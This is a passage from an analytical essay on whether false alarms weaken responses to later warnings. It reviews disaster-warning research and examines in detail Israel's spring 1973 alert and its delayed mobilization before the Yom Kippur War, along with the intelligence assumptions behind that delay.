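Recent work from Japan is just as divided. Kotani and colleagues studied the 2018 floods in 127 municipalities and found more deaths, injuries and property damage where the false-alarm ratio was higher. But the ratio was available only for whole prefectures, and there were only four, so any other difference between them could produce the same pattern. The ratio also came from warnings issued during the 2018 floods, and Kotani and colleagues had to assume that it had been the same beforehand.

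*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports a survey of 419 people in Chiba Prefecture about a heavy-rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. People who thought false alarms were common were about as likely to protect themselves as similar people who did not. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 997 people in the flood-prone region of Kyushu, in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. People's perceptions were not significantly related to the actual false alarm ratio, as in the American surveys by Lim and Trainor.

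UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) overstates the evidence in saying that a high false-alarm ratio has been shown to make warnings less effective over time. Some studies have found this effect but others have not, and the flood simulation by Sawada and colleagues cannot resolve the disagreement because it assumes the effect.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The largest study of how people respond to repeated alarms is *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023). It followed the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. In the spring, people moved quickly within minutes of an alert, but by late summer they moved much less.

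People appear to have been taking shelter less often, rather than finding it closer to hand. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the altitude of the phones dropped after alerts in the spring, as people went underground, but hardly changed by the summer. Learning to stand behind two interior walls at home does not explain the decline either, since the response fell just as much among people who were out of the house when the alert came.

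The researchers then tested the cry-wolf explanation by dividing the alerts into two groups according to how many recent ones in the same area had been false. If people were learning to distrust the alerts, the response should have declined less where most had been accurate, but it declined about equally in both groups. It declined somewhat more where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert, and the researchers concluded that the main cause was fatigue.

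The test counts against the cry-wolf effect but does not rule it out. It assumes that Ukrainians knew how accurate their local alerts had been over the past fortnight. Americans and Japanese did not know this about their tornado and flood warnings. Ukrainians may instead have judged the alerts by what they heard from across the country. The evidence for fatigue is also modest, since the extra decline among the most heavily alerted was small.

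Whatever its cause, the decline probably led to deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, and that 8 to 15 percent of the casualties that occurred could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they had in the spring. The decline was at least partly reversible, since people responded about 50 percent more strongly to local alerts on days when the government also issued nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence.

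A weaker response to later warnings can also be harmless. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, a study of text-message evacuation alerts during wildfires in Chile, found that phone connections dropped by 80 percent within an hour and a half of the first alerts. Later messages had less effect, presumably because many of the people who were going to leave had already left.

### Why the results differ

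Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure false alarms. Some use the false-alarm ratio from official records, which measures the warning service's performance. Most residents have only a vague idea of that ratio. Other researchers ask residents about false alarms, and the answers reflect the residents' own attitudes and behavior. Watanabe and colleagues raise the possibility that people who already distrust the authorities remember more alarms as false, which would make false alarms look more harmful than they are. But people who run to the basement at every warning have more occasions to notice that nothing happened, which would make false alarms look harmless or even helpful. The first bias may be stronger in Kyushu and the second in the American Southeast, though no one has tested this.

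People also disagree with forecasters, and with each other, about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues found that some residents counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, while others thought a false alarm meant the siren had gone off by accident. Respondents in Kyushu tended to consider a flood warning correct if the river reached a dangerous level, even if it stayed within its banks. When a warning covers a whole municipality, someone whose street stayed dry may consider it false even though the forecaster counts it as correct.

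The burden of responding should also affect whether people act, because a small loss of trust will rarely stop them from spending a few minutes in the basement. Tornado surveys may therefore understate how much false alarms discourage more demanding precautions. But burden cannot be the whole explanation, or people who had evacuated for a hurricane that missed them would be much less willing to evacuate again than Baker's analysis suggests.

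Perhaps those people were more forgiving because they could see why the alarm was false. People who left the South Carolina coast in 1996 could watch on the news as the same storm hit North Carolina. LeClerc cites research on drivers' warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognize the cause. In Kyushu, perceived false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt good about them. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that officials explain why they issued each warning, and that they call a false alarm a "practice swing" instead of using the Japanese baseball term for a swing and a miss. The advice is sensible, but their survey does not show that a new name would change anyone's behavior. People who felt relieved by a false alarm also tended to trust the weather agency more to begin with.

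Frequent warnings can also change how people interpret the absence of a warning. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada in which a policy of warning early and often led more people to evacuate at first. The advantage later faded, and when no warning came, participants took its absence as a reason to stay, so such a policy may do the most harm when a disaster arrives without a warning.

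### Reluctance to give the warning

False alarms can also discourage people from raising the next alarm. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expect blame if nothing happens. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people give warnings but nobody acts on them, because here the danger may go unreported even when others would have listened.

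In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 539 people imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million, which makes the expected number of deaths almost the same. Participants facing the unlikely storm were more willing than those facing the likely one to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous.

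The pattern also appeared among 498 elected local officials in the United States, who imagined warning of a loss of public revenue. It appeared among 500 AI researchers too, who worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm.

These warnings were imagined, and the differences were modest. Even those who had to give their names leaned slightly toward speaking up. But their fear of blame was reasonable. Caviola and colleagues described a warning to judges and lawyers, who rated the decision to give it as less justified if the danger had not materialized, even though the person warning could not have known it wouldn't. People were more willing to warn if someone else already had, and when the danger did not materialize, audiences blamed them less if the warning had included a probability.

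This seems to conflict with McClelland's observation that American terrorism analysts fear a miss much more than a false alarm. The difference may come from the analysts' job. After an attack, people ask the analyst responsible for warning why he was silent, but they rarely ask the same of a scientist who privately thought a pandemic was possible. Fear of blame could therefore make official services warn too readily and independent experts warn too rarely.

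### From householders to cabinets

Some of these findings should apply to governments. Ministers' beliefs about past alarms probably matter more than the number of alarms, and an explanation that satisfied them after the last false alarm might have kept them from discounting the next warning. The research also suggests that a false alarm may have done no damage. Many people listen to the next warning just as carefully, and some say they listen more carefully.

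Other features of the research do not carry over so well. The people in the tornado surveys lived in counties that had received about 12 warnings in five years, while a cabinet may have faced only one or two war scares in its whole term, too few to learn a false-alarm ratio from. Ministers instead remember a particular episode vividly, including who was right and who was embarrassed. Unlike householders, they can also call in the person giving the warning and ask for the evidence. This could keep them from dismissing a good warning because of its source's bad record, or it could make things worse if the argument becomes about the person.

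A small loss of trust also affects households and cabinets differently. If a tenth of households stop responding to tornado warnings, the other nine tenths still take shelter. A cabinet makes one decision for the whole country, so the same loss of trust will usually change nothing but will occasionally keep the entire army from mobilizing. An enemy, unlike a tornado, also watches how people respond and can stage false alarms on purpose.

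Surveys of householders therefore cannot settle whether the cry-wolf effect influenced decisions in a particular war. Historians need evidence from before the attack that someone with a say in the decision used the earlier false alarm as a reason to wait. Later recollections are much weaker evidence, because leaders who have just been surprised have a motive to blame the false alarm. It also helps to know what the same people thought before that alarm. If they had already dismissed the danger, the false alarm may have confirmed their opinion without changing what they did.

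## Israel in 1973: the spring mobilization and the October delay

Israel has released enough minutes and telegrams from 1972 and 1973 to show what several of its leaders thought about the danger of war before, during and after the spring alarm.

### Why Israel needed two days' notice

According to *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Bar-Joseph, 2009), Israel counted on 48 hours' notice, the minimum it needed to mobilize its reservists, who made up about 80 percent of its ground forces. The regular army had about 300 tanks in the Sinai, the desert Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967, and the defense plan relied on about 600 more from two reserve divisions. Until those arrived, only the regular army's tanks and the air force could support the few hundred infantry in forts along the Suez Canal.

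A full call-up was a heavy burden for a small country. In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Gawrych puts Israel's population at just over three million in 1973 and the army that fought in 1967 at 250,000 men. If the army was about the same size six years later, mobilizing every reservist would have taken some 200,000 people away from their jobs, or about one resident in fifteen. Business suffered during call-ups, according to a history of the war published by Macmillan.

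Military intelligence was responsible for saying when a call-up was necessary. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, the service promised in writing in 1972 that it was much more likely to give five or six days' notice than two. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the war for the government, found no grounds for an absolute promise of timely warning. Chorev's *Surprise Attack* (1996) cites Ehud Barak's view that any estimate of warning time is largely speculative, partly because the enemy controls some of the factors that determine it.

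The promise of advance warning made it seem safe to delay mobilization. Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan believed they would get at least two days' notice of an attack, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. The generals believed this too, and the Agranat Commission found that they had no detailed plan for the regular army alone to stop a surprise attack on both fronts.

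### The Blue-White alert

An earlier alarm came in November 1972, when the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting that Meir called to discuss the report. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal was "close to zero." David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted this but wanted to prepare because "Sadat can do illogical and stupid things." Dayan expected local shooting incidents rather than a full war. Two days later, Meir told the government, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Within weeks, Israel received news that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

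In April 1973 Israel received a more specific warning from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and an adviser to Sadat. Marwan had been selling Egyptian secrets to the Mossad for about three years. He sent the code word for imminent war, and the Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, flew to London to see him. Marwan said the attack would come in mid-May.

Ministers took the danger seriously and met senior officers at Meir's home on 18 April. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* recounts that Meir's adviser Israel Galili twice said Israel might avoid a war by agreeing to talks about returning to its old border, but she did not take up the idea. Dayan and Elazar began preparing the army for war, under the code name Blue-White. Zeira disagreed. He told ministers on 24 April that there were warnings of war within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur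 War archives giving insight into decision making*, but he and his head of research, Arye Shalev, judged the probability very low.

The alert lasted from April to August, but the call-up seems to have been modest. Brookings describes a limited call-up of reserves and a few units moved forward, and Chorev describes a partial mobilization. The spring call-up was probably far smaller than the full call-up Israel needed in October.

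Published figures for the cost of the spring mobilization differ widely, and one is a little over $11 million. They are hard to compare unless they cover the same things. A figure limited to army spending leaves out the work that reservists would otherwise have done, and a figure that includes new equipment counts things the army could still use in October.

Mid-May passed without an attack. Sadat may have intended one, but Israel's leaders did not know that and concluded that Zeira had been right. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses afterwards. Egypt left much of its artillery and bridging equipment near the canal when its spring exercise ended, so it had less to move in October.

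### From 1 to 6 October

Foreign intelligence sources gave Israel 11 warnings in September, according to QOSHE, before King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly on the 25th. He told Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. Military intelligence dismissed this as too vague. Dayan sent some tanks to reinforce the Golan Heights, the plateau Israel had taken from Syria in 1967, though he also thought war unlikely.

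On 1 October Egypt began what it had announced as a week-long exercise along the canal. Convoys arrived every night, and the noise of tractors kept the Israeli garrison awake. Zeira refused to call up extra analysts and left his "special means" of collection switched off. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Dayan and Elazar believed these were on and had found nothing of use. The lack of intelligence from them therefore gave the two men false reassurance.

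Meir returned from Europe late on 2 October and met a small group of ministers and officers the next day. Nobody had invited Zamir, and Shalev spoke for military intelligence because Zeira was ill. Shalev explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. He attributed the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack after Israel shot down 13 Syrian fighters in September. He also reminded Meir that his service had been right in May.

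But the evidence had become much more alarming since May. Aerial photographs of the Golan front showed 850 Syrian tanks, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. At the end of the meeting, Meir shook Shalev's hand and thanked him for calming her down. Security officials heard the same assessment at a larger meeting on 4 October and ordered no mobilization.

On 5 October Soviet transport planes began flying the families of diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which made little sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 of the planes had come, according to Israel National News. Military intelligence distributed a long review that listed the preparations on both fronts but concluded that war was improbable. Five of military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought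 war certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who read the review did not know that. Gilboa's *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded* describes a further warning "of a very rare kind" that arrived that afternoon, 22 hours before the attack, and had no effect.

Elazar was less certain than Zeira. He pointed out in the day's discussions that there was no proof the Arabs would not attack, according to The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*. With Dayan's approval, he put the regular army on its highest level of alert. JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War* reports his later account that he did this 27 hours before the attack, or about 11 in the morning. Neither Elazar nor Dayan called up the reserves.

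Marwan sent the code word for war again at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 October. Zamir flew to London and met him late that evening. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Israel received Zamir's report that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records Meir's reaction when her military secretary telephoned: "I knew that this would happen."

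At about 5 a.m. Elazar recommended full mobilization for the first time, along with a preemptive air strike, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*. Dayan resisted both. He told commanders to call up some reservists and evacuate the children from the Golan settlements, but not to order a general mobilization based on Marwan's report.

Elazar and Dayan took their disagreement to Meir's office at 8:05. Elazar wanted to mobilize the fighting forces extensively, while Dayan wanted only a partial call-up. Meir, who had no military experience, sided with Elazar. She said that if there really was a war, Israel should be in the best position possible. The call-up began at about nine, some five hours after the warning arrived.

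But Meir decided against the air strike. Elazar argued that it would destroy the Syrian air force, hit the anti-aircraft missiles and "save many lives," according to the minutes in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Dayan opposed it. Meir was tempted, but she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never let itself be accused of starting a war. At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first.

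The government was still in session when the sirens sounded at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than military intelligence had predicted. "So they did surprise us, after all," Meir said. The first reservists were just reaching their bases.

The late call-up was only one cause of the disaster that followed. Bar-Joseph reports that only three of the 300 regular tanks in the Sinai were in position when the firing started, because of a series of organizational mistakes. An earlier call-up would not have corrected those mistakes, but it would have put more troops behind the front. By the next morning the Sinai division had 103 tanks left, and Syrian forces had broken through on the southern Golan, where the first reserve troops arrived barely in time to stop them. Elazar said afterward that the war would "undoubtedly have looked different" if the reserves had been called up 24 or 48 hours earlier.

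### Was the spring alarm to blame?

The cry-wolf explanation holds only if the spring alert was costly, Israel's leaders thought it was unnecessary, and that belief changed what they did in October.

Chorev reports that critics at the time attacked Elazar's spring mobilization as expensive and unnecessary, but the expense was small compared with what an unprepared army could lose. If an October call-up had cost $11 million, as the spring one did, it would have been worth making at a 10 percent chance of war, provided that it prevented $110 million of losses. In the first 30 hours of fighting, Israel lost about 600 soldiers, 300 tanks and 34 aircraft. A full mobilization would have cost more than the limited one in spring and would not have prevented all these losses, but the comparison still favors calling up the reserves. Elazar's deputy, General Israel Tal, made much the same argument before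 the war. He told Elazar that an unnecessary call-up would waste money and spoil the reservists' holiday, which would be a shame, but that failing to call them up if he was right would be a disaster.

Zeira, Shalev and the critics thought the alert needless, but Dayan's and Elazar's views are harder to establish. Dayan's opinion seems to have changed. He had supported preparing for war in the spring, but Chorev quotes him as saying in July that he expected no general war for ten years. This is consistent with the false alarm having made him complacent, but does not prove it. Elazar is a less convincing example of complacency, since on 5 October he still thought the danger serious enough to put the whole regular army on alert.

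The best evidence that the spring alarm affected decisions in October is Shalev's reminder to Meir before the attack, in which he used the false alarm as a reason not to worry. But he also offered an innocent explanation for each army's movements, and Meir may have found those explanations more reassuring than his service's record. Zeira had put the chance of a canal crossing close to zero five months before Blue-White began, so the false alarm did not create the service's opinion, though it gave him and Shalev a better argument for it.

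Elazar did not ask for full mobilization until the morning of the attack, and Meir agreed within about three hours. His colleagues refused him the air strike, but for diplomatic reasons. This record fits badly with the claim that he had lost his credibility and could no longer persuade them. The embarrassment of May may have discouraged him from asking sooner, since he had overruled his intelligence chief in the spring and seemed to have been wrong. That is a reasonable guess, but only a remark of his own from that week could confirm it.

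Most of the leaders also still believed Marwan, the source of the false alarm, even though he had given the wrong date in April. In October Meir and Elazar acted on his report within hours, and only Dayan held out for a smaller response.

| | Strongest warning | Estimate by military intelligence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | Mossad reports that Egypt would open fire at the end of the month | Canal crossing "close to zero" | Plans for retaliation |
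| April and May 1973 | Marwan says war will come in mid-May | Very low probability | Limited call-up of reserves, some units moved forward |
| 1 to 5 October 1973 | Troop build-ups, Hussein's warning, Soviet evacuation | Low probability | Regular army on highest alert from 5 October, no reserves |
| Morning of 6 October 1973 | Marwan says war will come that evening | War that evening | Extensive call-up of reserves, no air strike |

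Israel called up reserves after its best source said when to expect a war, and it did so both before and after the false alarm. Without such a warning, Elazar largely accepted military intelligence's estimate in October 1973, as he had in December 1972. His caution in the first days of October can therefore be explained without the memory of the false alarm in May.

The events of 5 October fit this pattern less well. Marwan's code word arrived early that day, but Israel called up no reserves until the following morning. Zamir still had to learn the details, as he had in April, so the wait may have had nothing to do with the earlier mistake. But if leaders did discount a warning because Marwan had been wrong before, it would have mattered most that day.

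### Other explanations for the delay

Blue-White strengthened Zeira's standing more than it discredited anyone else. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) suggests that belief in Israel's deterrence gained most of its strength when his forecast of no war came true. This differs from the cry-wolf effect because trust in the skeptic grew, whether or not trust in the warnings fell. This trust in Zeira was more dangerous than it would have been elsewhere because only military intelligence analyzed intelligence in Israel, so Meir and Elazar had no second opinion to compare with his.

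Zeira's success in May was not good evidence of skill, since the British official who denied every year that war was coming would also have been right. It should even slightly lower the odds that Zeira was a good analyst rather than a man who always says no, because good analysts sometimes raise false alarms when no war comes.

Confidence in the regular army explains more of what happened. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) reports that on 19 April, before anyone knew how Blue-White would end, the air force chief assured Elazar that his planes could make up for the shortage of tanks in the Sinai and hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. In the weeks before the war, Elazar sent two more tank companies to the Golan and remarked, "We'll have 100 tanks against their 800." The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*, which quotes him, blames the failure to mobilize on contempt for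 the Arab armies after their quick defeat in 1967.

Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) also reports that on 5 October the leaders were no longer so sure that Zeira was right, but were confident that the regular forces could cope until the reserves arrived. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* finds that Elazar and Dayan misjudged how hard this would be. Their confidence explains why they put the regular forces on the highest possible alert, since they thought war was possible, but did not call up the reserves, since they did not expect a disaster. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they underestimated the loss that mobilization would prevent, a mistake that even a perfect record of warnings would not have corrected, and so they required too high a probability of war before mobilizing.

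Kipnis (2023) mainly blames politics rather than intelligence. He argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that their political conduct explains why they refused to strike first and failed to mobilize. The minutes of 6 October support him on the strike but less so on the reserves, because Meir ordered an extensive call-up that morning even though the diplomatic risks remained. Fear of provoking the enemy may have mattered earlier in the week. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, mentions both general overconfidence and a fear that total mobilization would lead to escalation. On the question of surprise, Meir said on 6 October both that she had known it would happen and that the enemy had surprised her.

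The evidence that the election was a cause of the delay is weaker. Israel was due to vote that autumn, and Chorev says Egypt and Syria chose October partly because they expected the campaign to distract Israel's leaders. That does not show that any Israeli minister opposed a call-up for fear of how voters would react.

### What the investigators concluded

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure, and the spring false alarm was not one of them. Military intelligence had clung to "the conception," the assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force. It had promised a warning that it could not guarantee. It had also explained away reports from the final days before the war as signs of an exercise in Egypt and defensive measures in Syria. The commission said that Zeira and Shalev could not remain in their posts.

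Bar-Joseph blames Zeira above all, but he argued in a 1995 article that Blue-White also contributed to the failure. According to Chorev's account of the argument, Zeira was so sure war was impossible that he came to care more about avoiding another expensive alert than about giving warning. If so, the false alarm affected the man whose job was to warn, rather than the people who listened to him. This is plausible, but Zeira had opposed Blue-White from the beginning, so it is hard to distinguish this motive from simple disbelief that war was coming.

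The commission judged Elazar separately and recommended his dismissal. It found "an unjustified delay in the mobilization of the reserves" and said he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. It said he should have recommended an extensive call-up by the morning of 5 October at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Even that deadline was only about 29 hours before the attack, well short of the 48 hours the reserves needed. The commission did not fault Dayan, reasoning that he had no duty to order more precautions than his generals proposed.

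## Entrenched assumptions that explain warnings away

An entrenched assumption is a belief about an enemy that analysts no longer test but use to interpret new evidence. Zeira had a theory about when Egypt would fight, and he judged each new warning by it. He had dismissed the danger of war months before the false alarm of May 1973. False alarms make people doubt whoever gives the warning, but an entrenched assumption makes them doubt that the event could happen at all, so they can dismiss even a first warning from a source they trust.

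King Hussein's warning of 25 September 1973 is close to a pure example of a warning dismissed because of entrenched assumptions. He had met Israeli officials secretly in May and August, and according to Brookings he sounded no alarm on either occasion, so he had no recent false alarm to damage his credibility. Zeira, Shalev and Dayan discounted his warning anyway because they thought the Arab armies were too weak to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk, had listened in on the September meeting and concluded that war was near, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

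### The Israeli conception

The Agranat Commission described the conception as two beliefs. With the factual premise that connects them to 1973, they make a short argument:

1. Egypt will not go to war until it has enough air power to strike deep into Israel, above all at the airfields, and paralyze the Israeli air force.
2. Syria will launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.
3. Egypt does not yet have that air power.
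4. So neither country will start a war soon.

The logic is sound, which was part of its appeal. But the second premise made any prediction of war depend on Egypt. An analyst who accepted the argument could not conclude that war was coming unless something changed in Cairo, however many tanks Syria sent to the Golan.

The first premise began as good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's source close to Sadat, had reported that Egypt would not attack without Arab partners and a way to blunt Israeli air superiority. Sadat believed he needed long-range fighter-bombers to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv. Marwan backed his reports with documents, including Egypt's order of battle and war plans. According to Brookings, Israeli analysts then went further than Marwan had, concluding that any Arab offensive was bound to fail and that the Arabs would therefore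 not fight for years.

In 1973 the premise stopped being true. Some time after April, Marwan reported that Sadat had changed his mind and now believed that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the canal and advance five miles into the Sinai, even without control of the air. In August the Soviet Union delivered a brigade of Scuds. Early in September, Marwan reported that Sadat had told the Saudi king he would go to war "soon, very soon." Sadat had dropped one of his conditions and met another. Although Marwan, the source of the conception, was now reporting evidence against it, Israeli intelligence did not change its conclusion.

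### Fitting the evidence to the assumption

In the last days before the war, Israeli intelligence found a separate reason to discount almost every sign of it.

| Evidence | Explanation at the time | Difficulty with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September: Hussein says Syria is in position to attack | Vague, probably guesswork | He cited a very sensitive source in Syria |
| 30 September: the CIA passes on a report that five Syrian divisions are ready to attack at twilight | Alarmist | It specified the forces and the time of day |
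| From 1 October: Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves ammunition to the canal | An announced exercise | The deployment along the fronts was the largest ever |
| 3 October: photographs show Syrian tanks and missile batteries massed near the Golan | Fear of an Israeli attack after September's air battle | The same missiles could cover a Syrian attack |
| 5 October: Soviet families leave, and an intercepted call from Iraq's ambassador in Moscow says the Soviets expect a war | None that satisfied Zeira | An exercise gives nobody a reason to flee |

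The exercise was the most useful of these explanations because troops, ammunition, bridging equipment and heavy radio traffic are all normal in a large exercise. Egypt had designed it to disguise preparations for war, and kept this secret from its own army. Israel later questioned some 4,000 Egyptian prisoners and found only one who had known by 3 October that the war would start on the 6th. About 95 percent learned it on the morning of the attack, so until then a spy in almost any Egyptian unit would have reported an exercise in good faith.

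Some officers saw the same activity as preparation for war. On 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command gave his superior papers pointing to an Egyptian attack. Shalev instead started from the conception and interpreted the evidence in light of it. According to an English text of the commission's findings, *Israel* (1974), he told Meir's meeting on 3 October that war seemed unlikely because the Egyptians had not changed their view of the balance of forces in the Sinai. Nobody present disagreed. By then, Marwan had reported that the Egyptians had changed their plans.

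An analyst who explains away each warning sign separately can badly underestimate the chance of war, even if each explanation is reasonable. Suppose he puts the chance of war this week at 1 percent, then sees six independent signs, each twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise. Together, the signs multiply the odds of war by 64 and raise its probability to 39 percent. But if he asks of each sign only whether an exercise could account for it, he will answer yes six times and leave his estimate at 1 percent.

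Real signs are seldom independent, since a single order to hold an exercise produces several of them. If three of the six signs count as one, the probability reaches only 14 percent, which is still well above the 2 percent threshold for mobilizing reserves in the earlier example.

The assumption also affected what Israel tried to find out. The Agranat Commission linked Zeira's failure to use additional means of collecting intelligence to his belief that he already understood the build-up. On 5 October his branch began to lose confidence, but in its summaries it still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low."

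### The same mistake in Washington

American analysts reached the same conclusion as the Israelis, although they had less at stake and several agencies to check one another. Their own post-mortem, written in December 1973, found that the evidence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and that the judgments drawn from it were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong (Penney, Ford and Nyren, 2013, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*).

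Some of them had been closer to the truth in the spring. In early May, the CIA paper *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (Schlesinger, 1973) warned that Arab military moves might develop a momentum of their own, and judged that the Israelis "probably are more concerned than their intelligence assessments indicate." In a joint estimate later that month, the intelligence agencies called war unlikely in the next few weeks, but added that if Egypt did attack, it would do so despite the military consequences.

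The best forecast came from the State Department's intelligence bureau on 31 May. Its Egypt analyst, Roger Merrick, thought Sadat had run out of diplomatic options and could start a war he did not expect to win, to force the great powers to intervene. The bureau's memorandum put war by autumn at a "better than even bet" (National Security Archive, 2013). Merrick also foresaw a prolonged oil embargo.

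On 30 September Henry Kissinger, alarmed by the Syrian tanks, asked for new assessments. The bureau now called an attack "dubious." The CIA found the military moves "very ominous" but argued that everything Sadat had done since spring suggested he was relying on political and economic pressure rather than war. On 6 October the CIA said that a war would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. Even after news of the fighting reached Washington, the committee responsible for warning found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

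The State Department retreated from its analysts' forecast before events had proved it wrong. They had predicted war by autumn, and autumn had barely begun. Merrick later recalled that his bureau kept arguing with the department's Middle East desk until the war broke out, so some of the bureau's staff may have still believed the spring forecast despite the official answer. The post-mortem called the episode "a case of wisdom lost" but did not fully explain it.

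Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, gives the reasoning that replaced it: an Arab attack could end only in disaster for the Arabs, any rational leader could see this, and Sadat and Assad were rational, so they would not attack. Merrick had agreed that Egypt would lose the fighting but thought Sadat might still gain from it. The agencies had themselves recorded that possible motive in May, but by October they were treating the prospect of defeat as if it ruled out an attack.

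Shryock, who bore much of the responsibility for the post-mortems, also thought the analysts "had been hardened by previous false alarms." This is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect played some part in Washington, though he wrote four years later and partly from memory. But the effect cannot account for every mistake. In July 1973 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency asserted flatly that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. They misjudged Egypt's abilities, and they could not have learned from cancelled attacks how well its army could build bridges.

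The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, did expect the war. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, shows from declassified histories that the agency had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. It had noticed changes in how the Egyptians protected their messages. Two days before the war it sent a briefer, an unusual step, to persuade the CIA's analysts, but they read the intercepts as further proof of a military exercise. The agency had made their work harder by sending about 200 reports a week, more than they could absorb. Most of those reports remain secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge how clear they were.

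### Why analysts hold on

On 27 October 1973, just after the Yom Kippur War ended, CIA director William Colby told Kissinger that his Middle East analysts had developed a "conceptual framework" that kept them from accepting fairly good evidence. His memorandum, CIA's *Critique of Middle East Crisis* (1973), describes what psychologists call confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Explaining away one awkward report takes less effort than rebuilding an assessment that has worked for years. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) adds that some assumptions are so familiar that analysts treat them as facts and never question them, such as the assumption in 1973 that "winning" meant winning on the battlefield.

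Everyone is prone to confirmation bias, so it does not explain why Zeira was certain while several of his subordinates were not. In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003) propose that personality explains the difference. People with a strong need for closure, meaning a desire for a firm answer and discomfort with ambiguity, tend to seize on an early answer and then "freeze," ignoring later evidence. On this account, leading Israeli intelligence officers froze on the accepted view that Egypt would not attack.

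The theory fits the Agranat Commission's description of Zeira as a very self-confident man who liked to give unqualified answers and acted as the final arbiter on intelligence. But it is easy to apply in hindsight, because decisiveness looks like a flaw mainly in people who turn out to be wrong. Bar-Joseph has also offered a less forgiving explanation. INSS's *Sudden Attack* summarizes his argument that warning failures often begin with deliberate acts by intelligence chiefs, such as Zeira's hiding a gap in his evidence by letting the leaders believe that his special means of collection were switched on when they were off.

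The way intelligence is organized can make one person's certainty harder to challenge, and Israel's leaders had no second opinion to set against Zeira's. After the war, the commission wanted other bodies to produce rival estimates. The American record suggests that rival estimates help less than one might hope. Washington already had several agencies and at least one well-argued dissent, but the agencies still reached the same conclusion, partly because they all deferred to Israel. When the CIA passed on Hussein's second warning, the Israelis told it not to worry. American analysts then counted Israel's calm as further evidence that no attack was coming, even though both countries were relying on much the same assumption.

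Even a correct estimate can discourage further thought. According to Shryock, the agencies concluded well over a year before India's first nuclear test in 1974 that India could explode a device at almost any time. They then nearly stopped reporting on the subject, and in the last months before the test they ignored the possibility in their publications. He suggested that "perhaps" the analysts felt they had done their duty.

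### 7 October 2023

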